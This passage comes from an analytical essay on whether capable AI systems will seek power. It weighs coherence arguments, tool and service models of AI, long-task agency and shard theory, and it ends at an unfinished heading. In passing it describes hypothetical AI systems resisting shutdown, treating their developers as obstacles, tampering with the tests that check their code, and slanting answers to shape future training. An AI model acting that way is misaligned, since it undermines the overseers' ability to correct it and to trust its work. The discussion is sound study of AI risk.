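None of this mentions human beings. By "AI psychology", Turner means anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including search algorithms and simple rules of thumb. One reader objected that the word suggests anthropomorphism, and Turner invited suggestions for a better title. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with an example about aliens. If we found a huge machine strung with superconducting cables, we could tell that aliens with advanced technology had built it even if we didn't yet know what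 it was for, because many different purposes could lead to such a machine. We would only need to suppose that the aliens chose the design because they expected it to achieve something, not that they thought like us.

A premise that doesn't mention humans can still be false for a particular AI, so anyone who expects an AI to seize power needs evidence that the AI chooses plans the way the argument requires.

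## Whether rationality forces coherent preferences

Some defenders of the argument think part of that evidence is available before anyone builds the AI, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its own resources. Omohundro argued this in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). They hold that an agent whose choices don't fit one utility function will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*, meaning another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A highly capable AI wouldn't make such mistakes, so it would behave as if it maximised expected utility. If they are right, coherent preferences follow from competence, so we don't need to assume them by analogy with people.

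### Losing ten dollars one cent at a time

The usual illustration is a money pump. *Coherence theorems*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose the agent has a slice of pineapple pizza and $10. It pays a cent to swap the pineapple for onion. It then makes two free swaps, onion for mushroom and mushroom for pineapple, because it likes each new slice better. It now has the slice it started with and $9.99. After a thousand rounds it has no money left.

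Maximising expected utility requires more than avoiding circular preferences like this one. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which give a probability to each possible outcome.

| Axiom | What it requires | An example of violating it |
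|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Being unable to rank two careers, even after one of them offers slightly more pay |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | The pizza circle |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a given chance of X (and otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z) | Preferring $50 to a concert ticket, but a coin toss for the ticket to a coin toss for $50 |
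| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, a gamble between X and Z beats Y at good enough odds and loses to it at bad enough odds | Refusing any risk of death, however tiny, for an extra dollar |

The theorem gives a compact summary of an agent's choices. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, but one number per outcome is enough to work out which of any two outcomes, or any two lotteries over them, the agent would choose. The proof doesn't involve money pumps or competence, so to get from "capable agents avoid losses" to "capable agents maximise expected utility", Omohundro and Yudkowsky need a separate reason for thinking that violating each axiom leads to losses.

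### A utility function for any behavior

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion, even if true, predicts nothing. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning. Any behavior maximises some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

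It is easy to prove that any behavior maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches at random, for example, maximises the function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to every other history. The same method can make the pizza eater coherent. If he likes onion best at noon, mushroom best a minute later and pineapple best a minute after that, his preferences don't form a circle, and he got something he wanted for his cent.

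Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything exactly. The axioms about gambles hardly matter there, so rationality requires only that the AI rank outcomes consistently. Shah finds it hard to believe that anyone could derive a catastrophe from that alone. He seems right, because an AI that ranked being switched off above everything else would also be consistent.

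*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Restricting what the preferences are about can make that connection. If the pizza eater cares only about which slice and how much money he ends up with, changing tastes cannot excuse the lost cent. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, uses this kind of restriction in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), where values concern only the state of the world at some final time.

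Under this restriction, coherence rules out some behavior, but the restriction needs defending. Training gives it some support, because a system rewarded for results would score badly if it kept returning to where it started. But developers also care how a system gets its results, as in the dispute over Gallow's random desires. An AI that cared about results and methods would differ from both the twitching robot and the agent in Wentworth's theorem.

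### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems that writers on AI risk cite and argues that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies, and neither is a similar one by Leonard Savage.

Other results concern sure losses, but only those caused by inconsistent beliefs. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't might pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. He loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*, and it gives him a reason to fix his probabilities, but it doesn't constrain what he wants. The *complete class theorem* connects dominated strategies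 with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness in his own derivation.

Completeness is easy to overlook because people can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one gap violates completeness. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life, although orthodox decision theory offers no advice to people who have them.

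There is a money pump for gaps too. Suppose an AI has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers it the album in exchange for both, then the egg alone in exchange for the album. The AI has no preference either time, so it might accept both offers and lose a dollar. But it doesn't have to accept them, whereas the pizza eater wanted every swap he made. The AI can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album rather than take the egg alone.

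Thornley proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent is immune to every money pump for completeness, yet no utility function represents its preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, but Thornley notes that its arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. Circular preferences like those in the pizza example are still a mistake, whether or not rationality requires completeness.

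Shah thought this was largely a dispute over words and answered with a small theorem of his own. It shows that if an agent has a price for swapping any situation for any other, and no series of swaps can return it to where it started with less money, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that an agent without circular preferences may still lack a utility function. Shah had already noted that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every swap. They eventually agreed on the facts, including that coherence theorems can't establish the case for AI risk by themselves. Shah thinks the case also needs reasons to expect goal-directed AI, and that there are plausible ones.

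Gaps could also make AI safer. Suppose an AI with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between being shut down today and being shut down next week. A small advantage to either option will then make it resist shutdown or seek it. An AI with a gap between the two would stay neutral despite small advantages, just as the extra dollar didn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have gaps of this kind.

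### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) pictures an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. A committee might, for example, change its pizza only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They will add either topping to a plain pizza, but once it has one, the member who wants that topping vetoes a swap for the other. Nobody can lead the committee through a series of swaps that returns it to the same pizza at a loss, yet no utility function over toppings describes its choices.

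Wentworth argues that when the number of options is finite, any preferences that don't run in a circle match those of some committee like this. He also applies the idea to financial markets, which are hard to exploit but generally have no utility function. How a market responds to an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth, and they won't hand it to one another just to make the market consistent.

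The committee describes how a system chooses, and the system need not contain anything like a committee. A single program with one gap in its preferences acts like a two-member committee even if none of its parts disagree. Incomplete preferences are therefore not evidence that a system lacks unity.

After a later argument with Nate Soares, Wentworth concluded that such committees have a reason to merge. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) illustrate this with their supposed tastes in pizza.

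| Pizza | Value to David Lorell | Value to John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose over a hundred evenings, John's veto leaves them with mushroom ten times and David's leaves them with anchovy ten times. If both give up their vetoes, the ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and the ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. Scoring each person's favourite topping 3, his second choice 2 and his last choice 1, David's total over those twenty evenings rises from 40 to 50 and John's from 30 to 40. If one veto mattered more often than the other, they could decide at random whether to drop it, with the odds set so that both still gain.

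After the deal, the committee ranks all five pizzas in a single order, as a utility maximiser would. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, whether through agreements among its parts or by modifying itself. They present the argument as intuitive, not rigorous, and list several weaknesses. The members may expect different offers or fail to agree on a deal. The members also ignore the future when they trade but somehow plan for it when they make the deal.

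Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss, not the incomplete preferences. Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows it can swap this for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule it keeps the mushroom, although both members would rather have pepperoni. An agent that looked ahead would give up the mushroom and then either keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni. Neither result is worse than mushroom for both members, so the agent avoids the mistake without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

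Wentworth objected that real agents often don't know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose a pepperoni offer will come later with probability *p*, and the committee would accept it. Taking the anchovy then has an expected value of 3 − *p* for David and 1 + 2*p* for John, while keeping the mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. David always does better in expectation with the anchovy, but John does only if *p* is above one half, so refusing it is a mistake by both members' standards only in that case.

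Thornley's reply refutes the claim that agents with gaps in their preferences must follow dominated strategies, but it doesn't show that the gaps will last. He admits that an agent may have no reason to protect them, because closing a gap doesn't lead it to make choices that it now disprefers. He also accepts that a designer who plans ahead could do better by giving complete preferences to a system that doesn't plan ahead. So training might still remove gaps that do a careful agent no harm.

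### Which inconsistencies are worth removing

Even when a money pump works in theory, an AI may not need protection from it. Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI systems will be well modelled as maximising expected utility, partly because the benefits of full consistency are smaller than they look. An inconsistency harms the AI only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means to do so. Most real exploitation doesn't depend on inconsistent preferences. Fraudsters lie, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than the other side, so an AI with perfectly coherent preferences could still fall victim to both.

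Consistency also has drawbacks. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, finding the choice with the highest expected utility takes more computation than any machine could manage. Developers could also use the effort of making an AI consistent to make it better at finance instead. Company boards use majority votes, which can produce circular preferences, yet competition hasn't forced companies to give up majority voting.

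An AI might not want to make its successor consistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could remove the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. But the successor would pay to replace C with A, and the original AI would regard that as paying to make things worse, because it prefers C to A.

Bales also points out that nobody has found a money pump that produces a guaranteed loss for agents that violate continuity. One such agent would pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and would also pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This behavior is odd, but each payment buys the agent a lower risk of disaster.

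Bales still accepts a weaker conclusion, that the work put into making AI capable may push it closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations it often encounters. Grace (2021) defends a similar position against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that being describable as coherent is different from being coherent, and that pressure to become coherent changes what a system does. An observer could explain the pizza eater's trades as a taste for variety, but if the eater wants to keep his money, his losses give him a reason to stop. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, adds in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that the arguments apply only to things that have preferences.

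Researchers could test this version of the argument, for instance by measuring the preferences of language models at different stages of training. If it is right, an AI's inconsistencies should disappear first where they harm its performance and training can detect the harm. An AI that buys and sells for its users should soon stop paying for series of trades that leave it where it started, but it might keep circular preferences about poems for years. Gaps, meaning pairs of options the AI doesn't rank, should last longer than circular preferences, because a careful agent can have gaps without losing anything. If harmful inconsistencies lasted as long as harmless ones, the supposed pressure toward coherence would be weak or absent.

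Pressure to remove circular preferences doesn't determine which preferences replace them. The pizza eater can break the circle by reversing any one of his three preferences, and his favourite becomes onion, pineapple or mushroom depending on which he reverses. Similarly, competition might make an AI's preferences consistent without making them favour power.

### What a coherent agent may still lack

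Even if the pressure led an AI to satisfy all four axioms, the theorems would establish only one of the five properties of a unified planner, coherent preferences. For example, a thousand copies of a model could each be a utility maximiser but work for a different user. If those users' interests conflicted, the copies together wouldn't form a single decision-maker.

The pizza money pump assumes an agent that lasts through several trades and carries its preferences from one to the next, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to last that long. A run of a language model that ends after one answer can make a bad trade, but it can't complete the cycle of trades. The axioms also don't restrict how soon the outcomes in a utility function must occur, so an agent can maximise expected utility while caring only about the next minute.

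The case for goal stability is slightly stronger. If an agent values a painting at $20 every Monday and $10 every Tuesday, a trader can sell it the painting on Monday, buy it back on Tuesday and make up to $10 a week. This gives the agent a reason to stop its values from swinging back and forth, but only if it cares on Monday about the money it will have on Tuesday. A trader couldn't repeatedly exploit a single, permanent change of goal in this way.

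## AI systems as tools and services

Coherence arguments apply only to systems that have preferences. Some critics think that even a very capable AI doesn't need goals of its own, because people can use it as a tool or buy its work as a service. If they are right, AI systems could be very capable without seeking power, even if power is useful for nearly every goal.

### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

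In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps to illustrate how advanced AI might work. Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was assessing the organisation now called MIRI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and tricking her into following it would not serve any goal of the program.

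Karnofsky thought that a tool and an agent could share most of their code. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it answered questions on the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could also work as a tool by listing its best answers with a score for each and leaving the choice to a person. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can leave the action out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to normally take the form of a tool. He complained that Omohundro had excluded this possibility by defining an intelligent system as one that has goals and acts on them.

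Yudkowsky had already argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software runs powerful searches without having goals. If a tool lacked data, it could list what its users should collect. This approach works for route planning, where the program can treat its map as fixed. It is harder when a problem takes hundreds of experiments and each result changes what to try next, since a person would have to approve every step.

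Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies a similar idea to the whole AI industry. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems perform tasks for people, including developing new services. Agents are one kind of product, and progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler writes that the usual picture of a superintelligent agent derives from "an idealized model of human decision makers", so he is criticising it as both idealised and anthropomorphic.

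AI development has only partly matched Drexler's picture. A few very general models now do much of the work that he divides among specialised services. But companies run those models in millions of separate conversations and combine them with other software, so their products don't look much like one superintelligent agent either.

### What training selects

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, updates the argument for language models. He first contrasts AI development with evolution. Animals that die without reproducing leave no descendants, so evolution shaped every animal ability around survival and reproduction. AI training instead adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and researchers keep the designs that learn efficiently and the training methods and data that produce useful systems. Nothing in this process directly rewards a system for continuing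 to exist.

According to Drexler, AI development usually produces *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role but has no standing goals between tasks. He compares this development to breeding cattle for docility or dogs for companionship, which makes the animals more useful to people and less fit for life in the wild. But a docile cow still wants to eat and avoid injury, because breeders started with an animal that already had those drives. Drexler acknowledges that language models have partly equivalent drives, because they learn to imitate human motives from human writing.

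Drexler's account of selection is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct, but Omohundro and Bostrom never relied on one. A system trained for task performance could still resist shutdown if training gave it a goal and it noticed that staying on would help achieve that goal. Drexler therefore also needs to show that training doesn't usually produce such goals.

### Knowledge that outlasts the system

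Drexler expects AI systems to accumulate skills and knowledge over long periods, but he doesn't think this requires a lasting self. Many copies of a deployed system can pool their experience through shared parameter updates. For example, if one self-driving car learns to handle an unusual junction, the whole fleet can learn it, and the knowledge remains when the owner scraps that car. A single product may also start dozens of models for short jobs and then discard them. Drexler sees the automation of AI research, which people call self-improvement, in the same way. It involves many tools that developers create, modify and replace, so no single system is improving itself.

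Knowledge can persist without a persistent individual, as when a fleet of cars shares updates. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a persistent individual either, only goals that last. If shared updates gave every car in the fleet the same goal, the goal could outlast any particular car. Each car would then have a reason to protect the updates but little reason to protect itself. Drexler's case therefore depends on whether shared updates pass on goals as well as skills.

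Drexler's main objection is that the convergence thesis applies only to systems that *act on* final goals. A language model can explain why a paperclip maximiser would resist shutdown without resisting shutdown itself. Unless a system meets this condition, the pursuit claim doesn't follow from the usefulness claim. Drexler complains that many writers drop the condition and apply the thesis to anything sufficiently intelligent.

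Drexler makes the condition sound harder to meet than it is. In a note, he describes final goals as long-term by definition, but Gallow's milk-fetching AI has a final goal that it could achieve within the hour. While shopping, it acts on that goal and has some reason to avoid being switched off. A responsive system could therefore meet the condition for as long as each task lasts. Its reasons for seeking power would usually be weak, because a short task leaves little time to gain power and use it.

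### Separate systems for planning, choosing and acting

Drexler also describes how people could take on very large projects without building an autonomous agent. He calls this a *Structured Agency Architecture* and models it on existing organisations. Suppose a city wants to protect itself from floods. Some AI models draft alternative plans, and others estimate their costs and look for flaws. Officials choose a plan or ask for changes. Other AI systems then carry out specific tasks with fixed budgets and permissions, while monitoring systems report the results so that officials can revise the plan.

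The arrangement limits each system's authority and resources, but not its intelligence. Drexler thinks greater intelligence helps in every role. He also thinks the arrangement avoids the familiar AI safety problem of making an agent accept correction, because the plan includes regular revision and no system has to give up a goal when the officials change their minds.

But the people in charge can choose well only if they understand the plans. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool looking for the most efficient plan may identify itself as its owner's best resource and recommend that the owner set it to work as an agent. It could do this because the plan scores well, without any wish for freedom. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern, repeats a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary of a plan may leave out a drawback people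 would care about. Gwern expects users to check less as they come to trust a tool more. Drexler accepts that his arrangement leaves some failures unaddressed and claims only that it reduces the risk.

### What Drexler concedes

The title of Drexler's 2025 essay is stronger than its argument. He agrees that developers could deliberately build systems with lasting drives, and that some selection pressures might produce such systems without anyone intending it. In a note, he gives the name *contingent agency* to goal-directed or self-preserving behavior that comes from particular conditions and isn't an inevitable result of intelligence. He lists several possible sources:

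- reinforcement learning, in which a system acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever earned reward;
- imitation of goal-directed human behavior;
- designs that keep a goal in place over time;
- economic pressure on AI systems or on the companies that run them, to which he adds "beware!"

Drexler argues that using reinforcement learning to train a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. The reward is a signal that changes the system's parameters, so the system need not treat it as something to collect. This seems right, but it leaves open what the system learns to pursue during a game.

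Drexler thinks the distinction matters because people can reduce contingent risks through training, design and regulation, whereas drives inherent in intelligence would be much harder to remove. Contingent agency is easier to prevent, but it could still be common. If the most profitable way to build AI uses reinforcement learning on long tasks, most developers may create the conditions he warns about.

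Drexler accepts that concerns about agents are important. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes another post in which he describes their importance as "assumed, not debated". But he worries more about systems that succeed too well at pleasing people, a danger that doesn't require a machine to seek power. Social media algorithms, for example, can keep users engaged while making them addicted or more polarised.

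### Two meanings of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses Drexler's essay to argue that the debate confuses two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have fixed drives that belong to a coherent self and include a deep impulse to survive, while software has narrow targets that depend on the context. Boudry says that current AI systems have only the software kind of goal and will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything.

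Boudry applies the distinction to a dispute about forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Séb Krier of Google objected that the group assumes AI "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". The forecasters replied that they expect many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this reply misses Krier's point, which was about whether each system has goals coherent enough to make it one agent, however many systems there are.

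The forecasters also replied that people in AI companies talk about AI systems' motives because doing so helps predict what the systems do. Boudry answers that other descriptions might work as well. Researchers could test this part of the disagreement by comparing how well the rival descriptions predict behavior in new situations.

Boudry's two meanings leave out the case that matters most to the argument that AI will seek power. An AI could have a goal that lasts for months and guides its plans without having a sense of self or an instinct to survive. Human goals fit his description poorly too, since people's preferences shift with how a question is worded or how soon a reward will come. A chatbot does nothing until it receives a message, but a program can send it one every minute, and the fact that it waits for input doesn't show what it will pursue once it is running. Boudry concedes that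 natural selection among self-replicating AI systems could eventually produce lasting drives and self-preservation, and he supports a ban on releasing such systems.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a related objection in his Computational Complexity post. He starts from the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, which only follows instructions. Simple instructions can produce very complicated behavior, and Fortnow warns that our failure to understand that behavior isn't evidence that the machine has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he says, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

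His warning about complexity is sound, but his conclusion doesn't affect the power-seeking argument. As several readers replied, human brains may also carry out computations, and people still have goals. A goal that came entirely from training could give a system the same reasons to gather resources as a goal from any other source.

### Why users might choose agents anyway

Even if AI systems can be built as tools, people may prefer agents. Gwern argues that agents will win commercially because users want results. Someone who looks up a route wants to arrive, and an investor wants profits more than advice. Waiting for human approval also slows a fast system down. If an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten more to approve it, making the AI a hundred times faster only cuts the total from 20 minutes to about 10. The AI's owner therefore gains more from removing the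 person as the AI improves.

Human supervision can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", players used to do well by choosing among moves that chess programs suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Karnofsky responded to an early version of this argument, which held that people would build agents to outrace their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His answer concerns what society should do, so it doesn't make people any less likely to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them, which is no longer in doubt.

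Gwern also thinks that agency makes systems more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to consult outside sources. It can also decline to act, so with enough training it should be able to match any tool and sometimes do better. But Gwern counts very small choices as actions, such as which part of an image a neural network examines closely. A network can make that choice without a goal about the world outside the image. The examples show that systems benefit from controlling their own computation, which is much less than the power-seeking argument requires.

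Companies have a commercial reason to build AI systems that act quickly and without approval, but a self-driving car can do that without any plans beyond the current trip. Drexler's 2019 report contends that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. That seems plausible for a firm that wants its parcels delivered, but less plausible for an owner who wants an AI to make as much money as it can, by any legal means, without asking him what to do next.

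### Overcoming obstacles and wanting things

In a 2023 MIRI post, Nate Soares argued that carrying out long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same, as long as "want" describes only behavior. Nobody thinks that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might begin to say it did if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it, found some apples and plugged itself in. Soares argued that a system that finishes a long project must likewise keep returning to some target.

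Soares added that the target need not be the one the AI's developers intended. Human desires for food, warmth and friendship once led people to have many descendants, but people with those same desires later invented birth control. An AI might similarly learn to pursue things that were correlated with success in training. If it is good at removing obstacles, it may treat developers who try to switch it off as another obstacle.

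He had explained elsewhere why an AI couldn't avoid this by writing out a complete plan for people to follow. For a project with 20 experiments, each with three possible results, the plan would need instructions for about 3.5 billion sequences of results. The practical alternative is to keep a reasoner running and let it respond to what happens.

Commenters replied that someone could ask the system for advice after each experiment. The project would then need only 20 consultations, because only one sequence of results occurs. The person asking would supply the continuity, and the AI would need no goal beyond answering well. This is a good reply to the claim that long projects *require* a system with a lasting goal, although it brings back the delays that Gwern describes.

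Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "wanting". A language model may find ways around obstacles when someone asks it to achieve X, but if it pursues Y just as readily when asked, its user controls what it "wants" by changing the request. The usual arguments about AI risk instead concern systems whose goals people can't control or test for.

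A defender of Soares answered that a system that wants whatever its user requests still wants something. The defender said Soares had linked long tasks only to wanting, and that whether people could see and control those wants was a separate question. The defender agreed that heavy use of reinforcement learning made continued control doubtful. This defense saves Soares's claim by weakening it, since the step from wanting to danger then needs its own argument.

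Another commenter described how an AI might complete a long project without a long-range goal. Suppose an AI works for six months, and every hour a person rates whether its latest actions seem likely to help. This training rewards the AI for doing what the rater will approve of, which could differ from caring about the result six months later. The commenter compared this to a company where a manager with long-term plans directs an employee who thinks only about today's work. Someone objected that such an employee still wants to satisfy the manager. That is true, but this goal may extend only to the end of the day.

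If a program keeps assigning a short-sighted model its next step, the two together might pursue a distant outcome that the model never considers. A manager and an employee can work this way when the employee thinks only about the current task. A critic who examines only the model could miss this. But if the goal is written in the program, people can usually read it and change it, which is much harder for a goal learned in training and stored in the model's weights.

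Christiano thought future systems could be dangerous, because a system that earns high reward in many different situations might well come to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He thought this would become more likely as systems improved. He tied the danger to success across many situations and saw no special connection with long tasks.

### Long tasks and long-range goals

The length of a task is the amount of work between its start and its finish. It differs from the horizon of the system's goal, which can be short or long whatever the length of the task.

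| | Goal concerns the near future | Goal concerns the distant future |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | A chatbot tries to answer one question well | A chatbot slants an answer to influence how people train later models |
| Long task | An agent spends six months on a project, doing each hour what its supervisor will approve | An agent spends six months on the same project so that a company will dominate its market for decades |

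In an intermediate case, an agent might care about the project's final result and nothing after that, which would give it a horizon of up to six months. Carlsmith's account of AI agents assumes horizons of more than about a month, so this agent would fit the account even though none of its goals outlast its work. It could have time to gain power and use it before the deadline. The distinction between long tasks and long-range goals therefore shows that the danger depends partly on whether training rewards final results or hourly steps, but it doesn't remove the danger.

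A reader of Boudry's essay argued that agents with coherent, lasting goals will arrive soon because the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing so quickly. The trend is real. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

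METR's time-horizon results show that AI systems can handle more than short, simple requests, but they are much weaker evidence about the systems' goals. The horizon is based on how long a person would need to complete a task, and a model may finish much sooner. METR also supplies the goal, and the score records whether the model achieved it. A model whose only goal is to follow its current instructions could therefore get the same score as one that completes the task to bring about an outcome ten years from now.

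A test for long-range goals would have to vary the instructions. Researchers could give a model many unrelated tasks, some with opposite aims, and check whether it keeps working towards the same later outcome. They could also check whether it sacrifices some success on its current task to bring about that outcome, or keeps pursuing it after the task ends. If its behavior changed completely with each new request, that would support Drexler's account of responsive agency, even if every task took a month.

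## AI systems as bundles of dispositions

An AI system may have no long-range goal and still have strong tendencies of its own. A chatbot might flatter anyone who shows it a poem and argue stubbornly with anyone who corrects its arithmetic, without any overall aim behind the two habits. Some researchers think trained systems are generally *disposition bundles*, whose behavior comes from many tendencies that different contexts trigger. This view differs from Drexler's account of AI as tools and services because the tendencies may include some that no user asked for.

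### How rewards could build a bundle

*Shard theory*, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope put forward in 2022, describes how training might produce such a bundle. They first developed it for people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations. The person now has a *shard*, an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

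A child may have one shard that inclines them towards plans for getting juice and another that inclines them towards plans for winning a parent's approval. The shards compete to influence which plan the child chooses, and the juice shard has more influence when there is a carton on the table. A shard whose plans are passed over too often fades away. The child can plan cleverly for juice in the afternoon and for approval at dinner without a single scale that ranks the two.

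AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, introduces shard theory in its interview with Pope as a view of AI that looks for similarities between AI training and learning during a human lifetime. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the theory to both people and AI models trained by reinforcement learning. In an AI, the training algorithm takes the place of the brain's reward centre and strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action. A coding model might therefore learn both to fix faulty code and to tamper with the tests that check it, if each earned reward on some training tasks.

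The likeness between brains and training algorithms is still a hypothesis, but it implies that a tendency should be strongest in situations like those where it earned reward. The behavior of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is consistent with this, but also with the agent having the single goal of reaching the end of the level. A better test would be to reward a system in a narrow range of situations and then put it in very different ones. If it found new ways to bring about the same outcome there, a single goal would explain its behavior better than a set of triggered habits.

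### Systems that only lean towards an outcome

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reaches a similar view without relying on a theory of training. No physical system could do all the computation needed to maximise utility, so Grace thinks anything with apparent goals, including people, is at best a *pseudo-agent*, which pushes towards certain outcomes without being a maximiser. She imagines a range of thermostats, from an ordinary one that switches the heating on and off to a cleverer one that also opens the windows. A machine far along the range keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

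Her argument depends on what she calls *weak pseudo-agents*, systems that make an outcome much more likely but resemble maximisers even less than people do. One example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough good rules it would tidy reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to get a tidy house, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. The usefulness claim is true of this robot, because staying switched on is useful for tidying, but the pursuit claim is false.

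A list of rules could hardly run a large company, so Grace also describes more capable systems. One behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the pattern of behavior it was designed to follow. This example is harder to accept than the tidying robot. A system that has to find new strategies in a changing market searches for means to an end, and something must keep that search within the limits of normal business. Imitating good managers might do that in situations managers have faced, but it gives less guidance in new ones. A few cases of such a system inventing effective but shocking strategies would be strong evidence against Grace's view.

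Grace doubts that the market will reward systems for being as close to maximisers as possible. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal causes a disaster, weaker versions of it should cause smaller problems, and customers would notice. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She adds that the market will probably still produce more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. In one of her scenarios, customers mostly want systems that transform an input in a known way, as the early GPT models did. That scenario looks much less plausible now that companies compete to sell agents, but her point about unwelcome side effects applies to agents too.

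### Language models as role-players

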